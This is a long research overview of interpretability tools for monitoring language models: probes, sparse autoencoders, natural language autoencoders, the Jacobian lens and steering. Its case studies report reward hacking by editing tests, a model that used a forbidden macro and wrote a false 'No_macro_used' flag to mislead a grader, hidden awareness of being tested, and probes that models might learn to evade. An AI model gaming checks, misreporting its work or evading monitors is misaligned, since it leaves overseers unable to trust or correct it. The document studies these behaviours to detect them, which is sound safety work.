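The choice of label mattered more than the choice of probe. On problems where the model could edit the tests, probes trained to recognise only successful cheating, with failed attempts as negative examples, had an AUC between 0.133 and 0.650 for recognising attempts to cheat. Training with every attempt to cheat labelled as cheating raised the AUC to between 0.962 and 0.998. Jiang and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, so a probe couldn't score well just by recognising problems that invite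 cheating.

Their best monitor combined activations with simple features of the finished files and reached an average AUC of 0.997. However, GPT-5.4 had access to some of those features when it assigned the labels. The model also edited the tests in 98.2% of the cheating cases where it could, which someone could detect by comparing files. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* similarly found that the cheating that emerged during training was often obvious from the output, and that the hidden kind that would justify a probe almost never appeared.

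*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of cheating often appear in a model's activations before its final output, so activations can still provide an earlier warning. That study trained classifiers on features from sparse autoencoders. Jiang and colleagues point out that its labels recorded whether a run came from a model trained to cheat or from a control model, so a classifier might partly learn to recognise the model version rather than the cheating itself.

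Jiang and colleagues also used probe scores as a penalty during training. Under strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The probe remained accurate as the model changed, although earlier researchers had warned that this kind of training could teach a model to hide its cheating. The experiment used only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and a more capable one might learn to evade the probe.

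### When real cases are rare

An AUC doesn't show how many of a monitor's alerts will be real. That depends on the threshold and on how common the behaviour is. If a share p of answers is deceptive, and the monitor flags a share t of deceptive answers and a share f of honest ones, then

share of alerts that are real = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a probe detects 95% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms, and checks a million answers.

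| Deceptive answers | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

At the cheating rates Goodfire found, nearly every alert from such a probe would be real. But if only one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, reviewers would have to read about 106 alerts to find one real case. Even if the probe caught every deceptive answer, only about 1% of alerts would be real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 honest answers. Measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of honest answers, and Cooney and colleagues' test of instructed lies had only about 5,000 examples, including the deceptive ones.

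A second check is more practical. If another monitor with the same error rates examined only the 10,094 alerts, about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones would remain, so 47% would be real. This assumes the two monitors make independent mistakes. If both mistakenly flag fiction, the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

Google DeepMind uses a similar arrangement to catch harmful users rather than deceptive models. Kramár and colleagues' work informed the probes that now monitor Gemini for cyberattack requests. In their experiments, a probe classified the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8% of prompts, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone. The probe by itself was about as accurate as the language model and used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute, because Gemini computes the activations anyway. But their methods did not significantly reduce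 the success of attackers who adapted to the monitor.

Anthropic combines internal evidence with a model's judgement in its pre-release audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the procedure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model then gives scores from 1 to 10 for properties such as awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the system card gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, a question that requires intervention experiments to answer.

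Labels are also easier to get for Google DeepMind's task, because people can write cyberattack requests and harmless look-alikes. The deception safety teams worry about most is a highly capable, misaligned model lying strategically about its goals, but Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers have no real examples of this, so they have to train and test their probes on lies they instructed or trained a model to tell.

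## Can a tool find what nobody thought to look for?

Training a probe requires labelled examples, so someone would have to suspect that a model gave worse medical advice to some users before they could build a probe to detect it. Sparse autoencoders, the most widely studied alternative, learn their directions from unlabelled activations. Two newer tools, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, turn activations into words. An auditor can read the output of any of these three tools without deciding in advance what to search for.

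### Rebuilding an activation from a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder computes a strength for every feature, and the decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, f is the list of strengths and x̂ is the reconstruction. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, and b_enc and b_dec are constants that are also learned during training.

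An invented dictionary with four directions, each of length 1, can rebuild the activation (3, 1.3, 1.6). To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder uses the same four directions, and the constants are zero.

| Feature | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Country | (1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Unfinished sentence | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.06 |
| Recipe | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.08 |
| Past tense | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.76 |

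The two strongest features alone give (3, 1.24, 1.65), with a squared error of about 0.006. All four give (3.46, 0.69, 1.60), with a squared error of 0.58. The larger set does worse because "past tense" overlaps with other directions, so the sum includes part of the activation twice. A trained encoder learns weights and constants that keep such features inactive.

The original training objective combines accuracy with a penalty on the strengths:

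loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active, but it also weakens those that remain. If one feature should have strength 3, training minimises (3 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 3 − λ/2. Researchers fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise training could double the lengths and halve the strengths, which would lower the penalty without reducing the number of active features.

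Newer designs avoid the weakening. A TopK autoencoder needs no penalty because it keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation, as in the example with k = 2. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so some activations can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to zero.

Real dictionaries are far larger. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) studied eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 numbers each. The largest autoencoder had 98,304 features, of which about 44 were active at a time.

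### From a feature to a description

Training produces directions without names. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to name them. A language model reads texts on which a feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, then proposes a concept that only the first group shares. To score the proposal, a language model marks which texts in a set contain the concept, and the researcher checks how well the marks match the feature's strengths. One feature in a general dictionary was active on mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish. Another, from an autoencoder trained on speeches in the US Congress, was active on criticism of Congress for failing to act.

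Feature descriptions can be wrong or too broad. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that a feature described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. Another feature, which seemed to represent living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 for finding the phrase "living room" in English sentences. On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. An auditor who trusted the description would have concluded from the inactive feature that the text didn't mention a living room.

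### Are the features the model's own units?

If features were the units in which a model computes, autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

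Training runs shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Paulo and Belrose then trained nine autoencoders on Pythia and found that, on average, about 35% of each one's features had no counterpart in the other eight. Features that recurred in more autoencoders tended to get better descriptions, but some that appeared only once were also clear, such as one for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations. A single training run can therefore miss concepts that an auditor would have understood. Autoencoders trained with the older sparsity penalty had more features in common than TopK autoencoders.

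The amount of training data also affects which features an autoencoder finds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B trained on smaller datasets with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference's, but only 2% of features matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Good reconstruction is therefore little evidence that an autoencoder trained on more data would find the same features.

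Ghosh and colleagues cite later work by Gerasimov and others, who found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that do recur between runs. Two autoencoders may learn different directions within the same plane. This would make the instability less serious for describing a region of the space, but a claim about one particular feature would still depend on the random start.

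Dictionary size also affects which features appear. A small autoencoder may have one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one has separate features for its letters, its digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. To test whether larger dictionaries only split existing features, Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary (cosine similarity below 0.7) tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed information. One such feature represented the phrase "make sure".

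Larger dictionaries also merge concepts. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, and a blue square activates both with strength 1. The sparsity penalty, which adds up feature strengths, is 2 if the autoencoder uses a separate feature for each, but 1.41 if it uses one "blue square" feature pointing halfway between them. Learning combinations therefore lowers the penalty, even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

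Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 dictionary directions of the first. It rebuilt a direction for Albert Einstein from parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they missed much of what the larger features represent.

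Feature absorption is a more serious problem for monitoring. A dictionary may have a general feature for words that begin with L and a specific one for "lion". When the text contains "lion", the specific feature can activate while the general one stays at zero. Similarly, a feature for lying could stay at zero on a common kind of lie that has its own feature. Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data did not systematically reduce absorption.

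### What does the reconstruction leave out?

Even the largest dictionary reconstructs activations imperfectly. Leask and colleagues replaced GPT-2 Small's original activations with reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained, on a scale where the original activations score 100% and replacing them with zeros scores 0%.

| Features in the dictionary | Active at a time | Squared error | Prediction recovered |
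|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The scale makes the autoencoders look better than they are, because it compares them with a model that has zeros at one layer, which predicts very badly. If zeros raised the prediction loss from 3 to 10, a recovery of 98% would leave the loss at 3.14, almost 5% above normal. An average also can't show whether the missing part matters for safety.

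In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get past a model's refusals. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources and with different jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks.

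Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes on the reconstructions also did worse than probes on the original activations, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs but kept them as a tool.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison with 113 classification tasks, from recognising basketball players to judging grammar. To build an SAE probe for each task, they chose the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They then picked the method that did best on each task's validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus SAE probes. With SAE probes included, they picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test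 data fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

Their results also show that a weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. When SAE probes could use every token of a text but the ordinary probe could use only the last one, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks. This fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probe could also learn which tokens to use. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared after the researchers found a strong baseline.

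### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues reply that these comparisons test the wrong use of SAEs. A researcher who wants to detect harmful requests already has the concept and can label examples. An SAE's reconstruction can only lose information about that concept, so an ordinary probe should do better. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher is trying to find the concept. For example, a researcher might ask which properties of a headline make people click on it. Surprise is a familiar concept, but the researcher may not have thought to test it, and an SAE's dictionary contains thousands of candidates.

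Both groups with negative results had some success in finding unexpected problems in datasets. Smith and colleagues used features to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. Their probes could have learned these differences instead of harm. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature for ungrammatical text disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. When three language models voted on 1,000 of its sentences, the result differed from the label 25% of the time.

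However, Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same suspicious sentences with logistic regression. On sentences with wrong labels, the feature still agreed with the language models considerably more often than the regression did, probably because the regression had learned from the faulty labels. An ordinary classifier also gives only one direction per task, while a dictionary can separate several reasons for the same result. Peng and colleagues' argument is therefore plausible, but dictionaries need to be compared with other ways of generating ideas, such as asking a language model to read the texts.

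Anthropic uses SAE features in a similar way in its audits. Researchers usually start from a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly, then look for the features active in it. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) report in *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* that this is difficult in practice because even a short conversation can activate thousands of features, many of which concern grammar or word choice.

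One proposed remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the autoencoder. If 50 features are active per token, a turn of 1,000 tokens has 50,000 feature strengths to examine, while its average has only 50. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. When a language model compared the two kinds of features as complete descriptions of a turn, it chose the averaged ones 77% of the time. The averaged features were worse for telling one turn from nine others (74% accuracy against 95%) because they leave out specific words.

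### Translating an activation into sentences

An SAE outputs a list of feature strengths that still needs interpretation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), that outputs a passage of ordinary text instead. An NLA consists of two language models, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study.

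The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which one token's embedding has been swapped for the activation, and it writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only this description and has to produce the original activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor gets close:

loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction of h from the text‖²

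This objective doesn't require readable text, and early runs sometimes drifted into gibberish that the reconstructor could still decode. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this step alone, the models explained about 30–40% of the variance of the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%. The descriptions therefore leave out at least a fifth of the variance, and nobody knows in advance whether the missing part includes a safety problem.

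Several audit cases show what the descriptions can add. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. When it replied in Russian in one conversation, the descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the user's reference to vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers guessed that the model had learned to infer users' native languages. They then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

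In another case, the user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model registering the conflict, not planning to deceive. A separate method that traces the influence of SAE features also showed that the earlier answer had outweighed the tool's result.

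An audit of Claude Mythos Preview found a more worrying example. The instructions forbade macros, which are shortcuts for running stored commands. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code that set "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions contained reasoning about using this line to mislead a grader, although the model never wrote any such reasoning down.

### Did Claude know that it was being tested?

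Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to measure how often Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. For each conversation, they drew 50 random tokens from the model's answers, and a language model checked the 50 NLA descriptions for references to a test. They flagged the conversation if any description contained one.

They flagged more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these ten, the model never mentioned a test in its written output. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations. When the prompts of 11 evaluations were rewritten to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, though some differences were small enough to be noise.

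The percentages mean little on their own. If the checker wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of conversations would have at least one false flag among their 50 descriptions, assuming independent errors. The measure can also miss cases. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the measure detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it, partly because few of the 50 tokens came from the relevant passage. It is therefore safer to compare two versions of an evaluation than to read 20% as the share of conversations in which the model knew it was being tested.

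### How far can anyone trust the descriptions?

A description may contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check such claims against the original text. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. True claims were also more likely to recur across neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

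Another concern is that the two models might develop a hidden code, in which the reconstructor interprets words differently from how a person would. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that the meaning doesn't depend on exact wording.

With all of these checks, the researchers can compare "this text is about Korean history" with the text, but they have no comparable record for "the model wants to mislead the grader". The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer a plausible motive from the topic. It sees only one activation, not the conversation, which limits such guessing but doesn't rule it out. An auditor should therefore treat a surprising motive as a lead and look for other evidence, as the researchers did with the faulty translations.

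The most direct comparison of NLAs with SAEs used a model with a planted fault. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this from users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent look for the root cause and varied the tools it could use.

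With an NLA, the agent could succeed without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help, whether or not the agent had the data. They revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea of exploiting a reward model. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found, so their advantage was in connecting the habits to a common cause. When the agent could search only the early training data, text search alone did well and the NLA added nothing.

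The comparison favours NLAs because the verbalizer started as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented study, while the SAE learned only from generic text. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the incriminating documents. The NLA's advantage is fair in practice, since an auditor can always copy the model under investigation, but some of what the verbalizer wrote may have come from its weights rather than the activation. The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

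### Words that the model has not said

The Jacobian lens is a simpler way to get words from activations. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, researchers measure how a small change in the activation h would change the final activation at the same position and at later ones. They average the resulting matrices over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

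J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

They then multiply J by h and apply the model's output step to score every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

The Jacobian lens uses the matrix J because layers can have different coordinates. Suppose activations have two numbers and the later layers swap them. If the output vector for "real" is (1, 0) and the one for "test" is (0, 1), an activation of (3, 1) seems to favour "real". J turns it into (1, 3), which correctly favours "test". The older logit lens skips this step. The Jacobian lens's result also does not change under any invertible linear change of coordinates at the layer it reads, because if h becomes Ah, J becomes JA⁻¹, and their product is still Jh.

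In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens produced words for things that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Its output indicated that the model had noticed a bug in some code and recognised a prompt injection among search results. During alignment tests, the lens produced words such as "fake" and "fictional". Two models with planted faults provide a better check, because the researchers knew what to expect. The lens returned "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code.

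The lens needs no second language model, so it takes much less compute to run than an NLA, which writes 500 tokens for each activation. An NLA would write about 5 million tokens to translate every token of a 10,000-token conversation. But the lens's list of words gives less context than an NLA's sentences. For example, "fake" could refer to the whole conversation or to a document within it. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

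### Alarms without a description

Coordinate-free tools offer another way to notice the unexpected. A change in CKA, a barcode or an estimated dimension can show that a set of activations differs from a reference set, without identifying the cause. The cause might be an attack, but it might also be a new subject, longer prompts or a different last word. In the fine-tuning experiments, for example, CKA showed where the models had changed but not how.

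A coordinate-free comparison that takes little compute could flag unusual layers or groups of conversations, and an NLA or the Jacobian lens could then suggest what is unusual about them. This would reduce the compute spent on NLAs, but it would miss problems that don't alter the overall arrangement of activations, such as one deceptive answer among thousands. An SAE could flag single activations, since a poor reconstruction suggests an input unlike the SAE's training data. Neither proposal has had the kind of test that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave NLAs, which used a hidden fault and several sets of tools.

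### Has an unlabelled tool found a safety problem first?

The audit cases differ in what first revealed the problem.

| Case | First sign of the problem | What the NLA added | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 answers in the wrong language | The answers themselves | A likely cause | Faulty training examples |
| Opus 4.6 ignores a tool's result | Automated tests of behaviour | An explanation that didn't involve planned deception | Influence of SAE features |
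| Mythos Preview hides a macro | The NLA, for the unspoken motive | Reasoning about a grader | A false statement in the code |
| Opus 4.6 suspects tests silently | The NLA, for conversations without written signs | An estimate of how often | More realistic prompts tended to lower the estimate |

The last two are the best candidates. In the macro case, someone who read the code closely could have caught the false statement, but not the reasoning about a grader. In many conversations, nothing in the text showed the suspicion of being tested. However, Anthropic already knew that its models could recognise tests, and the checker searched the descriptions for this. The NLA found new instances of a problem people already had in mind, which is useful but easier than finding a new kind of problem.

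The coordinate-free studies of attacks and untruthful answers offer no better example, because the researchers knew from the start which inputs were attacks and which answers were untruthful. The benchmark with the invented Oxford study comes closer, since the agent didn't know what the fault was, though it knew there was one. A stronger test would include models with and without faults, give auditors the same amount of time with and without each tool, and count false positives as well as discoveries.

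## Does the structure a tool finds drive what the model does?

An activation can contain information that the rest of the model doesn't use. Suppose an activation is (3, 2) and every later layer uses only the first number. A probe on the second number could be perfectly accurate, but changing that number would never change the model's answer. An accurate probe, a convincing feature description or a long bar in a barcode is therefore evidence only that a property can be read from activations, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses something, researchers change it and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

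### Three ways to change an activation

Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the activation h at some layer, and the model continues from the result:

h′ = h + αv

A larger α pushes harder, and a negative α pushes the other way.

Projection removes what an activation has along a direction d of length 1. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which applies it to a direction for the language of the text, gives the formula as

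h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

where μ is the average activation. Suppose μ is zero, h is (3, 1) and d is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 2.6, so we subtract (1.56, 2.08) and get (1.44, −1.08), which has a dot product of 0 with d. If μ isn't zero, the formula gives every activation the average value along d, so that later layers don't receive an unusual one.

Researchers can also change a single feature of a sparse autoencoder. If the feature has strength f and direction d, setting its strength to a gives

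h′ = h + (a − f) d

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) adds the autoencoder's reconstruction error back after the edit, so nothing else in the activation changes. Setting a to 0 switches the feature off. This removes less than projection does, because other features may overlap with d, and their contributions remain.

If adding v makes a model refuse harmless requests, v is enough to cause refusals, but the model may normally refuse for some other reason. Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it. If projecting out d stops the refusals, the model needed something along d. If the refusals continue, the model may not use d, or it may have another way to produce them.

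### Was it the direction or just the disturbance?

A large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes, so every intervention needs a control. The usual control repeats the experiment with random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular to the steering vector, so this control tests whether a push of that size is enough by itself to produce the effect.

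Equal length doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead match vectors by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. For a small push of strength c along v, this change is approximately

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where κ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after, and the matrix F measures how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. If vᵀFv is 4 for the steering vector and 1 for a random vector, the random vector needs twice the strength for a fair comparison.

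Luo and colleagues applied this to a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with users who are wrong. On average, 320 random vectors had 26.5% of the steering vector's effect, so that share of the apparent success didn't depend on information about the concept. None of the random vectors matched the full effect, and reversing the steering vector changed the effect from +4.2 to −3.9. The direction therefore mattered, but it wasn't unique, since vectors with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the steering vector had 73% of its effect.

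They also tested what the vector had changed by writing two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. Across two models and two scoring methods, the vector always improved the score when the user was wrong, but in three of the four combinations it worsened the score when the user was right. The vector may have made the models more contrary rather than more truthful, and testing only prompts with mistaken users would have missed this.

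Experiments that remove a subspace need similar controls. Removing two subspaces with the same number of dimensions can change activations by different amounts, so *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares each removal with a random one that changes activations by the same amount. It then subtracts the accuracy lost after the random removal. If removing an emotion subspace lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points and the matched random removal lowered it by 4, only 6 points would count as evidence about emotion. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds a control that rebuilds the vector after shuffling the positive and negative labels.

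### Good probes that point the wrong way

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared reading with use in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model the names of 8,000 people, each followed by "was born in 19", and looked for a direction that represented the year of birth. To test a direction d, they took two people and replaced one activation's component along d with the other's:

h′ = h + (d · h_other − d · h) d

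If the model uses d, its predicted decade should change to the other person's. The table compares directions found by ordinary linear regression, by regression with a penalty on large weights, and by fitting to the results of such swaps.

| Direction | Variation in birth year it explains | Typical error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 93% | 3.7 decades |
| Regression with a penalty | 75% | 2.7 decades |
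| Fitted to swaps | 31% | 2.5 decades |

Without any intervention the error is also 3.7 decades, so swapping along the direction that read birth years best accomplished nothing. The reason is in the weight that regression gives to each principal component of the activations:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose one component has variance 4 and covariance 2 with the birth year, and another has variance 0.01 and covariance 0.01. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 1, so the component that hardly varies dominates the probe. If λ/n is 1, the weights become 0.4 and about 0.01.

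Some of the 93% is overfitting, since the regression had 4,096 weights for 8,000 examples and the researchers measured its fit on those same examples. But the same failure occurred in a small transformer for which they used every possible input up to a certain length, so random sampling can't be the whole explanation. They also chose the penalty's strength by its results on swaps, so a penalty chosen only for accurate reading might work less well.

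In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how much a small change in them affected the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Switching off 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of answers, and switching off 54 flipped 27%. Switching off equally large sets of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and switching off random features flipped about 1%.

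On statements not used for the rankings, the gap was smaller, at 12% for the shared features against 8.5% for the probe's own. The flips also didn't make the model more honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct. The shared features do influence the answer, but in this setting they control something closer to a tendency to say "True" than to honesty.

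### Why did Claude choose the wrong answer?

*Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, traces one behaviour from the model's activations to its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 questions correctly when given two options. When a sentence before each question stated a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The model still answered rather than refusing, but it often gave the wrong letter.

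The stated purpose did not seem to change what the model took to be true. A feature that is normally active on correct answers was weaker than before, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. The attention heads that normally copy the letter of the right option were often attending to the wrong one, so the problem arose earlier than it would have if a late layer had reversed a correct choice.

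These heads compare a query from the position where the model answers with a key from each option. Normally, a query feature for "an answer is needed" matches a key feature for "correct answer", which raises the attention score of the right option. When the prompt gives a harmful purpose, the query also contains a feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect". This feature interacts with key features for harmful content to lower that score. In one head, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features.

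An example with invented numbers shows how this could mislead the model. Suppose the right option gets 4 points for being correct and loses 3 for being harmful, while the wrong option gets 1 point and loses none. Both end up with 1 point, so the model chooses almost at random, which fits the measured score of 48.1%. A model that consistently withheld the right answer would score close to 0%.

If the account is right, weakening the "refuse and redirect" feature should remove the 3-point loss. Negative steering on this feature alone did so, restoring accuracy to 93%, and steering only the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same result. Making the wrong option seem more harmful should also help, and strengthening the harm feature on that option raised accuracy to 81%.

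But weakening the harm feature on the right option should also have worked, and it didn't consistently. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model's assessment of harm may be spread over many features and layers. They also found that "refuse and redirect" interacts with parts of the activation that the features don't reconstruct, so the account is incomplete.

The write-up doesn't report a control that steers with random vectors. This matters less than usual, because a random disturbance should push accuracy on two-option questions towards 50% rather than raise it to 93%. A more informative control would weaken other features related to refusal, to test whether they have the same effect. The base model, before Anthropic trained it as an assistant, answered every question correctly despite the harmful purpose, so the behaviour appeared during later training. Goel and colleagues present the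 results as preliminary work on one model and one small set of questions.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that suppressing evaluation awareness in the model raised its measured rate of misaligned actions from zero to about 8%. As a control, the experiments also used ten random feature vectors of the same length. These produced no misaligned actions, so the rise wasn't just the result of disturbing the model.

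The effect depended heavily on the scenarios. The 8% came from one artificial set. The rate rose to only a few percent in a second set and stayed at zero in a third. The 8% was also the maximum over several vectors, most of which had smaller effects, and the researchers had adjusted the steering strength to make effects visible. They couldn't rule out that steering had made the model reason less carefully in some cases.

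An intervention shows what altering a representation can do, which may differ from what the representation does in normal use. Anthropic therefore also tested whether natural variation in these features predicted behaviour in an earlier version of the model, and found that it did so better than chance, but only weakly. The model's awareness of being tested probably explains some of its good behaviour in these scenarios, but not most of it.

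Nanda emphasises in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts was enough to get a useful result, and that this didn't require understanding the whole network.

Interventions can also reveal differences that observation misses. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built models that interventions could distinguish from safe ones but static checks, including a probe, could not.

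### How well does steering work?

The most systematic comparison is by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from the feature descriptions of a public set of sparse autoencoders and tried to make two Gemma 2 models include each concept in answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

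score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and a zero for any of the three makes the whole score zero. A model that writes fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the user's question therefore scores zero. The table also shows how well each method detected the concept in text.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
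| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA, a low-cost form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.62 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
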